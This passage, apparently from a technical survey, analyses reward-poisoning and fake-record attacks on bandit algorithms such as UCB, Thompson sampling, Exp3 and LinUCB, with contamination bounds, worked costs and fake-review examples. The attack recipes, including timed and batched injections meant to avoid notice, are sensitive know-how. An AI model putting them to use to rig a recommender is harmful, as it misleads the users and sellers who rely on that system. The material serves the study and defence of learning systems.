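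*Beyond Reward Suppression* also finds epsilon-greedy easier to attack when fake records are inserted before the algorithm starts. When the target's mean is at or very near the bottom of the range, Zeng and colleagues' attack needs on the order of T^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3) records against UCB or Thompson sampling, for a fixed number of arms. About √(T log T) records are enough against epsilon-greedy. They prove a matching lower bound only for UCB.

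For rewards altered during the run, the log T lower bound for UCB is a theorem, while Zuo's lower bound for epsilon-greedy assumes normally distributed rewards. Zuo's bound should extend easily to bounded rewards, because its proof uses only a bound on sampling error that also holds for them.

For Thompson sampling, Zuo's theorem would give a lower bound of only √(log T), and these papers do not prove a log T lower bound with bounded rewards. There is a plausible argument for such a bound when there are two arms. Two observed averages can differ by at most 1, so Thompson sampling chooses an arm with N pulls in a given round with probability at least roughly exp(−N/2). While N is well below 2 ln T, this probability is high enough to produce many more pulls before the run ends. The attacker would then have to cancel the gap over order log T pulls, whatever rewards it reported.

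## Attackers who do not know the algorithm or cannot see its choices

The attacks that need the least contamination require the attacker to know which algorithm is running. In Zuo's attack on UCB, for example, the margin grows like exp(N) with the number of pulls N. Epsilon-greedy with c = 20 shows the better headline about 220 times in a million rounds, so an attacker who mistook it for UCB would have to push that headline's average about 10⁹⁶ below the other's by the end.

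Zeroing works without this knowledge, but rewards must have a minimum for the attacker to report. Liu and Shroff designed an attack for the case where rewards have no minimum and the attacker knows neither the arms' mean rewards nor the algorithm.

### Estimating the gaps during the run

Liu and Shroff call the attack ACE, for "adaptive attack by constant estimation". Whenever the algorithm pulls a non-target arm i, the attacker subtracts

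max(0, average true reward of arm i − average of the target + β(N_i) + β(N_A))

from the reward, where β is the same confidence width as in the attacks on UCB and epsilon-greedy. The difference between the averages estimates the gap, and the two widths allow for both averages being wrong in the unhelpful direction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker subtracts more than the true gap every time, but never more than 2β(N_i) + 2β(N_A) too much. The attacker has to know the noise level σ.

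With two arms, a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the attacker subtracts about 1.6 from a reward when each arm has been pulled once and about 1.1 when each has been pulled a hundred times. No single change is very large, because the attacker alters each reward separately instead of using the newest reward to correct the arm's whole average.

Suppose the algorithm's regret without an attacker is O(log T) with probability at least 1 − δ, for some δ below 1/2. Theorem 4 of Liu and Shroff states that under ACE, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the algorithm pulls the target T − o(T) times and the contamination is of order

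Σ_i (D_i + 4β(1)) · log T,

where D_i is again the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds the target's. The regret is therefore linear if the target is suboptimal.

The printed proof has a gap. It reuses the argument for the constant attack, in which the algorithm faces an ordinary bandit problem with fixed means. Under ACE, the amount subtracted changes as the estimates improve, and the target arm's apparent advantage shrinks towards zero, so a regret guarantee for fixed reward distributions does not apply.

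The difference matters for UCB because ACE's margin shrinks at about the same rate as UCB's exploration bonus. After N pulls of an arm, ACE has placed its observed average roughly 2σ√(2L / N) below the target's, where L = ln(π²KN² / 3δ), and the arm's bonus is 3σ√(ln t / N). Both shrink like 1/√N, so their ratio changes slowly with further pulls, and UCB keeps pulling the arm until 8L exceeds 9 ln t, which happens when N is of order t^(9/16). By this estimate, which is not in the paper, the attack still succeeds against UCB, but its contamination grows like T^0.56 instead of log T. Adding a fixed extra margin, as Jun and colleagues do, would restore logarithmic growth.

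For an arbitrary algorithm, an attacker who knows any number below the target's mean can more simply report that number for every non-target pull. The observed rewards then have fixed distributions, and the proof for zeroing also applies here.

Liu and Shroff simulated ACE on two arms with normally distributed rewards, σ = 0.1 and gaps of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, over 100,000 rounds and 100 trials. Under attack, epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling all pulled the target arm a number of times that grew linearly, and the contamination was higher for larger gaps. ACE needed slightly more contamination against epsilon-greedy, and much more against UCB, than the attacks that Jun and colleagues tailored to each algorithm. Of the three algorithms, UCB took the most contamination to attack with ACE.

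That ordering fits the estimate because epsilon-greedy has no exploration bonus for the attacker to overcome, and Thompson sampling has a smaller one than UCB.

### Algorithms built for adversarial rewards

An algorithm for adversarial bandit problems seems like a natural remedy, because its guarantees hold for any table of rewards between 0 and 1 that is fixed before play. Its regret is how much less reward it collects than the best single arm in hindsight.

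The standard example is Exp3, which keeps a weight for each arm and picks arms with probability proportional to their weights. After each pull, it divides the loss (1 minus the reward) by the probability with which it chose that arm, then multiplies the arm's weight by exp(−η × the result). The division compensates for how rarely Exp3 tries some arms. With a suitable learning rate η, regret is of order √T.

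Ma and Zhou prove in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* that a strong attacker can still steer every such algorithm to a target arm with o(T) contamination. The reduction behind zeroing applies here too. Before play, the attacker writes a false table of rewards in which the target is the best arm, then reports the entry for whichever arm the algorithm pulls.

If the target's true reward is always at least ρ > 0, the attacker only needs to set the other arms' rewards to zero. An algorithm with regret at most M·T^α then makes at most M·T^α / ρ non-target pulls on average, and the contamination has the same bound. For Exp3, this bound is of order √T.

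In the headline example, the standard bound on Exp3's regret is about 1,670 over a million rounds. Under zeroing, Exp3 would show the better headline at most about 4,200 times, and the attacker would erase at most about 2,500 clicks. Erasing 415 clicks was enough to defeat UCB. Exp3 may therefore take several times as many erased clicks to defeat, but its regret bound is about three times the 550 estimated for UCB.

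Zeroing fails when the target's own reward is 0, so Ma and Zhou also raise the target's reward in round t to at least t^(α+ε−1), where the attacker chooses ε. Because the other arms' rewards are set to 0, the target needs only a small lead, which can shrink over time. This avoids the linear contamination that Jun and colleagues found when an attacker only raises the target's reward.

With a larger lead, the attacker has fewer non-target pulls to falsify but must add more to each of the target's rewards. These two sources of contamination are of the same order when ε = (1 − α)/2, which makes the total of order T^((1+α)/2). For Exp3, the lead is t^(−1/4) and the contamination is of order T^(3/4). The attacker has to know α, or an upper bound on it, but not the algorithm.

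### Why Exp3 cannot be misled for less

Ma and Zhou use a two-armed example to prove their lower bound of order T^α for attacks that must work against every algorithm with regret O(T^α). The better arm always gives a reward of 1, and the target arm always gives 1/2.

In any round, Exp3's expected probability of choosing the better arm falls by at most η times the expected loss it observes from that arm. The arm's true loss is 0, so all of that loss is contamination. The probability starts at 1/2, and a successful attack has to bring its average over the run close to 0, so the attacker must add at least about 1/(2η) of contamination. With η proportional to T^(−α), Exp3 has regret O(T^α) and the required contamination is of order T^α.

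Lowering the learning rate η makes Exp3 harder to mislead, but it increases the ln K / η term in the regret bound at the same rate. Once this version of Exp3 is fixed, the proof doesn't rely on the attacker's ignorance, so an attacker who knows the algorithm and its learning rate must contaminate the rewards just as much.

The lower bound matches the zeroing attack when the target's rewards stay above 0. Ma and Zhou leave open whether T^((1+α)/2) is necessary when the target's rewards may be 0.

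The simulations ran for between a thousand and a million rounds, with 10 trials each. In the first problem, the target arm always had a loss of 0.5 and the other arm had a loss of 0.

| Rounds | Share of rounds in which Exp3 chose the target | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.5% | 185 |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 872 |
| 100,000 | 96.3% | 3,670 |
| 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 14,500 |

In the harder problem, the target had the maximum loss in every round. With ε = 0.25, Exp3 chose it in 92.4 per cent of a million rounds, compared with 0.8 per cent without an attacker. The attacker used 114,000 units of contamination, or more than a tenth of a unit per round, so contamination that is sublinear in theory can still be large at a realistic horizon.

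Ma and Zhou also attacked ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 that Yang and co-authors designed to tolerate a contamination budget stated in advance. In the first problem, ExpRb chose the target in 98.3 per cent of a million rounds when set to tolerate a budget of √T (1,000 units), and in 63.2 per cent when set to tolerate T^0.9 (about 251,000 units). The attacks used about 17,300 and 368,000 units respectively. Both exceeded the budget, so the results fall outside ExpRb's guarantee and do not contradict it.

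Even a regret guarantee that held under attack might not stop an attacker from promoting a target arm. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1/√T and the other always gives 0. Choosing the worse arm in all T rounds produces regret of only √T, which is within the normal regret of Exp3. If two products are equally popular, a seller who gets the system to show only one of them causes no regret.

### Attacking without seeing the choices

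All of these attackers respond to the arm that the algorithm has just pulled. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) instead studies a weak attacker that never learns which arm the algorithm chose. The attack has three periods.

1. For the first C₁ rounds, it sets the rewards of all arms to 0, including the target's.
2. For the next C₂ rounds, it sets the target's reward to 1 and the others' to 0.
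3. It then stops.

Ordinary zeroing requires an attacker who stays to the end, because UCB collects only as many zeros from the better arm as are needed at that moment. The observation-free attack avoids this requirement by zeroing the target's rewards too at first. While every arm returns zeros, the algorithm divides its pulls about equally, and the better arm collects enough zeros to last for the whole run. The second period then gives the target a high average.

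The simulation by Xu and colleagues shows how they set the length of the first period. It uses two arms with means 0.9 and 0.8, a horizon of 50,000 rounds, and a UCB with the smaller bonus √(ln T / N). The first period lasts 34 rounds, or about 17 pulls of each arm. After 17 zeros, the better arm's bonus is √(10.82 / 17), or 0.798, just below the target's mean of 0.8. The second period lasts 66 rounds, and after these 100 rounds UCB almost never pulled the better arm again. The same periods worked against Thompson sampling. Against epsilon-greedy, the attack used 150 rounds in each period, after which the algorithm pulled the better arm only when it explored.

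The UCB in the headline example has a larger bonus. The better headline must collect about 691 zeros, as under ordinary zeroing. This takes about 1,380 rounds because the worse headline is shown in half of the rounds. Lifting the worse headline's average back to 0.4 takes roughly another 460 rounds of false clicks. The attacker therefore controls about 1,850 rounds, plus a safety margin, whereas an attacker who sees each choice erases 415 clicks.

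Xu and colleagues count a round as corrupted if the attacker changes the reward of any arm, chosen or not. For a target with mean μ_A, their bounds on the number of corrupted rounds are:

- of order K log T / μ_A² for UCB and for Thompson sampling with rewards of 0 or 1
- of order εT / μ_A + K, up to logarithmic factors, for epsilon-greedy with a constant exploration rate ε.

The probability of failure is of order 1/T for UCB and K/T for the others. The number of rounds in which the algorithm does not pull the target arm is of the same order as the corruption.

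Epsilon-greedy requires more contamination because it keeps collecting uncorrupted rewards after the attack ends. With ε = 0.01, it shows the better headline at random about 5,000 times in a million rounds. To keep that headline's average below 0.4, the attacker must record about 2,500 zeros for it, so the first period alone takes about 5,000 rounds if the algorithm breaks ties at random. The same reasoning gives only about 110 zeros for the decreasing schedule with c = 20.

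### What makes an algorithm vulnerable to this attack

Xu and colleagues note that strong and weak attackers are equivalent against deterministic algorithms such as UCB. A weak attacker can therefore target UCB with the zeroing attack, which requires less contamination. The observation-free attack also works against randomised algorithms, because the attacker needs only a rough idea of how often they pull each arm.

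Xu and colleagues call a bandit algorithm "mean based" if it chooses using only each arm's average observed reward and number of pulls, and meets two conditions. The probability of choosing an arm must not fall when its average rises, and must not rise with its number of pulls if its average is below the best. They prove that for every mean-based algorithm with sublinear regret in normal conditions, there is some problem on which o(T) corrupted rounds make its regret linear. An average does not depend on the order in which rewards arrived, so each of a few hundred early zeros counts as much as any later reward.

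The proof compares three problems: one with the full attack, one with an attack on only the opening rounds, and one with no attack. If the algorithm does well on the last two, it must favour the target in the second period of the full attack and then rarely try the best arm in the third, so its regret is linear. This general theorem only guarantees that a vulnerable problem exists, whereas the bounds for the three standard algorithms cover any target whose mean is not too close to 0.

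Exp3 is not mean based, and it withstands this attacker. Its regret on the altered table is of order √T, and C corrupted rounds can change the comparison with the best arm by at most about 2C, so the true regret stays sublinear whenever C does. The attack by Ma and Zhou succeeds because a strong attacker needs to corrupt only the entries that Exp3 sees. Their false table differs from the true one in nearly every round, so a weak attacker would have to corrupt nearly every round.

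The attacker in the basic version must know the horizon, the algorithm and the arms' means, but does not need to see any rewards. If it does not know the means, it can extend the first period while it estimates the target's mean from the true rewards, and the total contamination stays of the same order. The printed stopping rule uses the number of times the algorithm has pulled the target, which this attacker cannot see. In this model, the attacker sees every arm's reward in each round, so it can use the number of rounds instead.

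### What each attacker needs and spends

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Sees choices? | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, by Liu and Shroff | Noise level | Yes | Log T according to the theorem; about T^0.56 against UCB by the estimate above |
| Ma and Zhou, target's reward always above a fixed positive level | Lowest possible reward | Yes | T^α |
| Ma and Zhou, any target | Lowest possible reward and regret rate α | Yes | T^((1+α)/2) |
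| Xu and colleagues, UCB or Thompson sampling | Algorithm, horizon, and means or true rewards | No | K log T / μ_A² |
| Xu and colleagues, epsilon-greedy with constant ε | The same, including ε | No | εT / μ_A + K, up to logarithmic factors |

For UCB with rewards between 0 and 1, Rangi and colleagues' log T lower bound also applies to attackers who cannot see the choices, because every alteration they prepare counts toward their total contamination. The observation-free attack's contamination therefore grows with T at the lowest possible rate. In the headline example, the attack still needs more than four times as many units as zeroing. Xu and colleagues do not prove how much of that difference is unavoidable.

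## False records in the data an algorithm learns from

The attacks described so far change a reward on its way to the algorithm. Attackers can also edit stored rewards or add false records, such as fake reviews. Someone who adds records can fabricate them for any arm, including arms the algorithm has not pulled. But they cannot remove the honest records, and more of those keep arriving after the attack.

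### Editing a day of stored rewards

On the news site described by Liu and Shroff, which updates its algorithm every night, the attacker edits the rewards stored from T rounds just before the update, so that the algorithm will choose the target arm A in the next round. For UCB, the attacker looks for the edits with the smallest sum of squares that satisfy, for every other arm i,

ȳ_A + e_A + 3σ√(ln(T+1) / m_A) ≥ ȳ_i + e_i + 3σ√(ln(T+1) / m_i) + ξ

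Here m_i is the number of stored records for arm i, ȳ_i is their average reward, e_i is the average edit to them, and ξ is a small margin. The attacker cannot change which arms the algorithm pulled, so the bonuses are constants and the constraint is linear in the edits. Minimising a sum of squares under linear constraints is a convex quadratic programme, which standard software solves efficiently. A solution always exists because Liu and Shroff put no limit on the rewards, so the attacker can raise the target arm's rewards enough to satisfy the constraints.

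(For Thompson sampling, they replace the exact probability of choosing the target with a simpler bound. They add up, over the rivals, the probability that each rival's draw beats the target's. The constraint is then no longer linear, but it is still convex.)

With two arms, the attacker keeps the sum of squared edits smallest by making most of the shift on the arm with fewer records, because shifting the average of m records by e adds at least m·e² to that sum. Suppose epsilon-greedy has shown the better headline to 900 readers and the worse one, the attacker's target, to 100, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4. The attacker raises the target's average by 0.18 and lowers the better headline's by only 0.02, bringing both to 0.58. Raising the target's rewards is efficient in stored data because the target has few records there, but it is wasteful for an attacker who intercepts rewards online.

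Liu and Shroff tested the attack on five arms with noise σ = 0.1. The target arm's mean was 0, and they drew the other four means at random between 0 and 1. They ran each algorithm for 1,000 rounds, edited the data, and repeated this 1,000 times. Every attack succeeded. They measured the size of the edits by the "poisoning effort ratio", which is the square root of the sum of squared edits divided by the square root of the sum of squared original rewards. The ratio stayed below 10 per cent for epsilon-greedy, 5 per cent for Thompson sampling and 2 per cent for UCB.

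These percentages are not the share of records changed. In the headline example, the optimal edit changes all 1,000 records, but its ratio is about 8 per cent. An attacker who can only turn non-clicks into clicks would change 20 records, or 2 per cent, with a ratio of about 19 per cent.

UCB probably has the lowest ratio because its exploration keeps the arms' indices close together, so even a bad arm's index is never far below the highest. By a rough estimate, UCB has tried the target arm only once or twice in a typical trial, and raising those one or two rewards by less than 0.3 is enough to make UCB choose it next. Epsilon-greedy has no exploration bonus, so the attacker has to close the whole gap in average reward, which is typically about 0.8.

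The edits are small partly because the attack only has to work until the next update. Suppose the site shows the target all the next day and collects about 1,000 unaltered rewards for it that average 0. To keep epsilon-greedy on the target after the second night, the attacker would have to shift the average reward across about 1,000 records instead of two or three. By the same calculation, the effort ratio would be about 70 per cent.

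### Adding fake records while the algorithm runs

In Zeng and colleagues' 2025 paper, the attacker can only insert fake records, not alter real ones. Each fake record consists of an arm and a reward within the legal range. The algorithm treats it like any other record, updating the arm's average and adding one to both the arm's count and the round number. The attack succeeds if the algorithm pulls the target in T − o(T) honest rounds while the number of fake records grows more slowly than T. Zeng and colleagues also add up the distances between the fake rewards and the arms' true means, to compare the total with contamination in the earlier papers.

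Under UCB, a fake complaint harms a rival arm by lowering its average reward and by increasing its count, which shrinks its exploration bonus.

In the headline example with the bonus √(8 ln t / N) and a million rounds, an attacker who knows the means can wait until UCB has shown each headline once, then insert about 690 fake records of readers who saw the better headline and did not click. The headline's average is then almost 0 and its bonus stays below 0.4 until the end of the run, so UCB does not show it again. Each fake record is 0.6 below the true mean, so the total contamination is about 415. Zeroing needs the same contamination, but under zeroing the site still shows the better headline to 691 real readers, compared with one reader here.

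An attacker who starts later needs far more fake records. After 100,000 rounds, UCB has collected about 98,000 real records for the better headline, and an attacker needs about 59,000 fake ones to stop UCB from choosing that headline for the rest of the run.

A real attacker has to learn the target arm's mean first, so in Simultaneous Injection, the attack by Zeng and colleagues, the attacker waits before injecting false data. The attack runs as follows for each rival arm i.

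1. The attacker waits until the arm has N = ln T / δ₀² records, where δ₀ is a number the attacker chooses.
2. It computes a threshold ℓ = (average of the target) − 2β(N_A) − 3σδ₀, with the same confidence width β as in the attacks on UCB by Jun and colleagues.
3. It inserts n = N · (average of arm i − ℓ) / (ℓ − r_min) records with the lowest legal reward, r_min.

The number of fake records, n, solves (N · average + n · r_min) / (N + n) = ℓ, so the arm's average falls exactly to the threshold. By the earlier result on UCB's return time, an arm that far below the target, with that many records, gets no more pulls before round T. Each rival requires on the order of log T fake records.

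An attacker that waits needs more fake records. If the attacker knew the means in the headline example and chose the best δ₀, it would wait for about 1,900 honest records and then insert about 5,300 fake ones, nearly eight times as many as an attacker that acts at once.

The theorem also assumes that r_min is more than 3β(1) + 3σδ₀ below the target's mean. Ordinary clicks cannot meet this condition, because a mean on a scale from 0 to 1 is at most 1 above the minimum, and 3β(1) is above 3 when σ = 0.5, the value Zeng and colleagues use for their film ratings. They also offer a weaker condition, which uses 2β(N_A) instead and only has to hold at the moment of the injection. A target with a mean of 0.4 can meet it after collecting a few hundred records.

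The attack on Thompson sampling has the same three steps but uses a lower threshold to allow for lucky draws, and the amount of fake data it needs has the same form. Zeng and colleagues also prove a general version for any algorithm, such as epsilon-greedy, that gives an arm only a limited number of further pulls once its average is below the leader's. In the headline example, misleading epsilon-greedy takes about 110 fake non-clicks, the same number of zeros as in the observation-free attack.

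### Small batches

A burst of several hundred bad reviews would attract attention, so Zeng and colleagues also analyse an attacker who can insert at most f records per arm at a time and must then pause. Their Periodic Bounded Injection splits the n fake records into batches. After each batch, the attacker uses the arm's average and count to calculate when its bonus will be large enough for UCB to return to it, and schedules the next batch before then. The limit on batch size does not change the bound on the total number of fake records.

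The calculation works only if the first batch pushes the rival's average below the target's. Adding ten fake non-clicks to 1,900 honest records lowers their average only from 0.6 to 0.597, so UCB keeps showing the better headline and collecting honest records. Getting the average below the target's 0.4 takes at least one fake non-click for every two honest records, and an attacker who cannot add them at that rate never gets it that low. A limit on batch size therefore forces the attacker to start while the rival has few honest records.

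Zeng and colleagues tested both attacks on ten arms over horizons of up to a million rounds, with 20 runs at each horizon. For UCB, the arms were films from MovieLens, a public collection of volunteers' film ratings, and rewards of 0 or 1 were simulated from each film's average rating. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the target, the least popular of the ten films, 99.68 per cent of the time under either attack. The waiting period, in which each of the nine rivals collects 346 records, would account for nearly all the remaining rounds.

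In a control experiment, the attacker inserted the same fake records at random times. UCB then chose the target in 0.02 per cent of rounds, so the attack depends heavily on timing.

The Thompson sampling test used synthetic arms with means from 0.45 to 0.9 and very little noise. The algorithm chose the worst arm 99.99 per cent of the time after an average of 17.65 fake records in total. That number does not apply to clicks or star ratings, which cannot fall below a fixed minimum. Each of the nine other arms had about 14 honest records when the attack began, and bringing their averages down to 0.45 with rewards of 0 would take about 70 fake records in total. The test must therefore have allowed fake rewards well below 0.

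### Praise or complaints before launch

Like zeroing, all of these attacks require more contamination as the target's mean approaches the lowest possible reward. A fake-review buyer would instead praise the target. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng and colleagues work out when this is worthwhile.

The algorithm starts with a log of past data, as many real systems do. The attacker sees a small log of genuine records, adds fake ones before launch, and can do nothing afterwards. The size of the attack is the number of fake records. For the main results, the attack succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, UCB chooses the target arm in every round after launch.

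Fake high ratings for the target lose influence as UCB keeps pulling it and collecting honest rewards. If the attacker inserts n_A top ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, they raise the target's average by only about n_A / T at the end of the run. Fake low ratings for a rival keep their influence, because UCB never pulls the rival again and so collects no honest rewards for it. But each fake low rating counts against only one rival, while fake high ratings help the target against all of them.

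Suppose the target's mean is practically 0 and the attacker wants its average to be at least ρ until round T. This takes about

ρT fake top ratings for the target.

Each rival has an average of about 0 after the complaints, and its bonus 3σ√(ln T / n) must not exceed ρ. This takes n = 9σ² ln T / ρ² complaints per rival, or

9σ²(K − 1) ln T / ρ² complaints in total.

A higher ρ requires more praise and fewer complaints. The sum is smallest at ρ = (18σ²(K − 1) ln T / T)^(1/3), where it is of order T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3).

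At this point, two thirds of the fake records go to the target, however many rivals there are. Raising ρ by 1 per cent adds 1 per cent to the praise and cuts the complaints by about 2 per cent, because the number of complaints is proportional to 1/ρ². These changes cancel at the optimum, so praise records must outnumber complaints two to one. Thompson sampling gives the same split, since the spread of its draws shrinks with the count in the same way. For epsilon-greedy, the number of complaints is proportional to 1/ρ, and the attack needs the fewest fake records when half are praise and half are complaints.

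If the target's mean μ_A is well above 0, its uncorrupted rewards keep its average high enough that the attacker doesn't need to inflate them. The attacker sets ρ close to μ_A, so the contamination needed is of order K log T / μ_A², or K log T when μ_A is fixed. The transition between the two cases occurs when μ_A is around (K log T / T)^(1/3).

For UCB in the main example, with one rival arm and a million rounds, the attacks that need the least contamination are roughly as follows, ignoring the target arm's own exploration bonus.

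| Target's mean | Complaints needed without praise | Praise in the cheapest mix | Complaints in the cheapest mix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 691 | 0 | 691 | 691 |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 0 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.05 | 44,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 41,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 million | 50,000 | 30,000 | 81,000 |
| 0 | impossible | 60,000 | 30,000 | 91,000 |

An attacker who could only hide the rival's rewards had practically no way to promote the advertisement that one reader in a hundred clicks. Adding false rewards for that advertisement makes the attack possible, but it takes a number of fake records equal to about 8 per cent of the total number of rounds. For a target with a mean reward of 0, the proportion falls from 9 per cent at a million rounds to about 1 per cent at a billion.

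### Why the attacker cannot do better

Zeng and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for UCB. The argument looks at the final round, in which UCB must still choose the target. By then about T honest rewards have diluted the praise, so for a target near the minimum the index exceeds the lowest reward by at most about ρ = n_A / T. As in the earlier estimate for UCB with bounded rewards, each rival's bonus must then be below ρ, which requires at least 9σ² ln T / ρ² records for each rival. If M is the total number of complaints, substituting for ρ gives

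n_A² · M ≥ 9σ²(K − 1) T² ln T

up to terms that become negligible. For a fixed total n_A + M, the left side is largest when n_A is two thirds of the total. The attacker therefore needs at least the total derived above, and any attack that comes close to it must spend about two thirds on praise. If the attacker tolerates some pulls of rival arms after launch, up to the same order as its budget, it must still put a substantial share of its records on the target.

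Between the extremes, the bounds match only if the attacker can tell how good the target is. The attack cautiously estimates the target's mean as its average in the honest log minus 2β, or as the minimum reward if that is higher. With five honest records per arm and σ = 0.5, 2β is almost 2, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the estimate is always the minimum. The attacker then adds the full amount of false high rewards even for a target with a mean of 0.4. To use a smaller attack, it would need more than 200 honest records of the target or knowledge from elsewhere. The theory assumes a small honest log, and Zeng and colleagues leave open how a large one would change the amount of contamination needed. More honest records make averages harder to move, but they also reduce the bonuses the attacker has to overcome.

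### Promoting *Glitter*

The tests in *Beyond Reward Suppression* also use MovieLens. Zeng and colleagues counted a rating of four stars or more as 1 and anything lower as 0. They chose *Glitter* as their target because it had the lowest nonzero average of any film, with only 11 of its 669 ratings at four stars or higher. The other arms were the most-rated of the remaining films, and each arm started with five uncorrupted records.

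UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after launch, in every run and at every horizon and number of arms tested. The baseline was an online attacker who sets the reward to 0 whenever UCB pulls a rival. Under that attack, with ten arms and a million rounds, UCB still chose rivals in nearly half of the rounds. This fits the earlier estimate that this version of UCB would need more than 100,000 zeros from each of the nine rivals before it stopped choosing them. As the horizon grew, the amount of false data used in the new attack approached the theoretical minimum, and the share of it that was praise approached two thirds.

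The number of fake records the attack needs grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, but it can still be large. For ten arms and a million rounds, the formulas in the paper give roughly 125,000 fake records, or one in eight.

Results were similar for Thompson sampling, which never chose a rival film after the attack began. The new attack needed less contamination than the baseline, except with the smallest number of arms. Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on epsilon-greedy using synthetic arms, and the algorithm chose the target every time it wasn't choosing at random.

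### Fake reviews in real markets

As evidence that fake reviews are bought and sold, Zeng and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck, Davide Proserpio and co-authors, *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure*. Sellers on Amazon recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five-star reviews, and sometimes paid them a commission as well. This supports the assumption that attackers can buy plausible records for an arm of their choice. It does not show that anyone has used such records to steer a bandit algorithm, and none of the three papers discussed here documents an attack on a deployed one.

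Zeng and colleagues see a qualitative match between this trade and their two-thirds result, but the match is loose. In the theory, praise is worth using only when the target's average is close to the bottom of the scale, and a 3.4-star average is not. The match is closer when the target has many rivals, because the attacker must post complaints against each one. With a thousand rivals and a million rounds, praise would be worth using for any target with a mean below about 0.48, but for a mean of 0.4 the attacker would need more than 600,000 fake records. Sellers have a simpler reason to buy five-star reviews, to influence the shoppers who read them.

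The MovieLens tests don't establish how such an attack would work on a real site. They take only each film's average rating from the data set, simulate rewards as independent random draws based on that average, and use an algorithm that accepts every record. Most people who rated *Glitter* had chosen to watch it, and people who were recommended it might rate it differently. A recommendation system also usually records who gave each rating, combines the tastes of similar users, and may filter suspicious accounts. In the 2025 paper, Zeng and colleagues list user identities, collaborative filtering and the risk of detection among the things their model omits. They note that an attacker can make the fake ratings look more natural by mixing in some higher ones, as long as the batch's average stays low enough, but this requires more records.

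Their model also assumes that the algorithm gets data on an arm only when it pulls that arm. On many sites, customers find a restaurant or a film by themselves and review it. These reviews dilute fake complaints about a rival, just as honest rewards dilute fake praise for the target. In the headline example, suppose that for every hundred rounds, one extra reader finds the better headline through a search engine and the site logs the result. Over a million rounds this adds 10,000 honest records, and the attacker needs about 8,600 fake non-clicks instead of 690. Over a billion rounds the attacker needs about five million, because the number required now grows in proportion to T.

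## Linear bandits, where some attacks cannot be cheap

An attacker needs a lot of contamination to make a rival arm look worse when the learner keeps receiving uncorrupted data about that arm. In a linear bandit, uncorrupted rewards from the target arm can have the same effect, so sublinear contamination is not enough to promote some targets.

In a linear bandit, each arm i has a known vector x_i of d numbers. Its mean reward is the dot product x_i·θ, where θ is an unknown vector that all the arms share. If θ = (0.4, 0.6), an article with the vector (1, 0) has a mean reward of 0.4, one with (0, 1) has 0.6, and one with (0.5, 0.5) has 0.5. An algorithm that has learned the first two values can predict the third without showing that article.

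Sharing θ across arms restricts the attacker. Changing the target's rewards takes linear contamination, so the attacker has to leave them unchanged, and the algorithm learns the target's mean almost exactly. This fixes the estimate of θ along the target's vector, so the attacker can distort the estimate only in directions perpendicular to that vector.

### Two rivals for the same target

Suppose θ = (0.4, 0.6) and the target is (1, 0). If the rival is (0, 1), the target's rewards depend only on the first number in θ. The attacker can report 0 for the rival every time, and the algorithm will learn the false parameter (0.4, 0). This is the headline example again, with the worse headline as (1, 0) and the better one as (0, 1).

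If the rival is (2, 0) instead, it earns 0.8. Every parameter consistent with the target's uncorrupted rewards has first coordinate 0.4, so under any such parameter the rival's expected reward is twice the target's.

An attacker might still try this against LinUCB, a standard algorithm for linear bandits. LinUCB estimates θ from all the rewards by least squares, then pulls the arm with the highest sum of estimated reward and exploration bonus. The bonus is larger for vectors in directions with little data. The estimate and bonus for (2, 0) are both exactly twice those for (1, 0), so LinUCB ranks the target, (1, 0), above (2, 0) only when the target's sum is negative.

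The attacker can make the estimate negative with one very low reward for the rival. LinUCB then pulls the target, and the true rewards push the estimate back up. The estimate has the same sign as the sum, over all rounds, of the pulled arm's first coordinate times the observed reward. True rewards add at least 0.4 per round to this sum on average, and C units of contamination can subtract at most 2C. Ignoring noise, the estimate can therefore stay negative for at most 5C rounds, so keeping LinUCB on the target for a million rounds takes at least 200,000 units of contamination.

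### Which targets an attacker can promote

In *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2022) work out the general condition for attackability. They call a problem attackable for a given target if, for every algorithm with sublinear regret, some attack with o(T) contamination makes the algorithm pull the target T − o(T) times.

Write x_A for the target's vector and θ_∥ for the part of θ that lies along it. The attacker looks for a vector v to add to θ_∥, and the best choice solves this problem:

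maximise ε, subject to

- x_A·θ_∥ ≥ ε + x_i·(θ_∥ + v) for every other arm i
- x_A·v = 0
- the length of θ_∥ + v is at most 1.

The bandit problem is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε is positive. The first constraint makes the target arm look better than every other arm by at least ε, and the second keeps the false parameter consistent with the target's unaltered rewards. The optimisation is a convex quadratic programme, like the one for editing stored rewards.

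The third constraint keeps the false problem within the class that the algorithm's guarantee covers, because linear bandit algorithms usually assume a limit on the length of θ. It matters when a rival's vector is nearly parallel to the target's. With θ = (0.4, 0.6) and the target (1, 0), a rival at (1.5, 0.5) appears to earn 0.35 under the false parameter (0.4, −0.5), so the attack is possible. For a rival at (1.5, 0.2), the second number would have to be below −1, which makes the parameter too long. (An algorithm that does not enforce the limit might still fall for it.)

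Wang, Xu and Wang give an example in which an attacker can make either of two rival arms look worse than the target, but not both. The true parameter is (1, 1), the target is (0, 1) with a mean of 1, and the first rival is (1, 2) with a mean of 3. (They ignore the length limit here.) A false parameter of (−2, 1) makes this rival appear to earn 0. The second rival is (−1, 2), which has a mean of 1. The false parameter's second number must stay at 1 to leave the target's mean unchanged. Its first number would then have to be below −1 to make (1, 2) look worse than the target and above 1 to make (−1, 2) look worse, which is impossible.

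The average of the two rivals' vectors is (0, 2), twice the target's vector. Whatever false parameter the attacker chooses, the rivals' average reward is therefore twice the target's, so at least one rival beats the target. A standard duality argument gives the general condition. If we ignore the length limit, an attacker cannot promote a target with a positive mean with little contamination if and only if some weighted average of its rivals' vectors equals the target's vector times a number that is at least 1.

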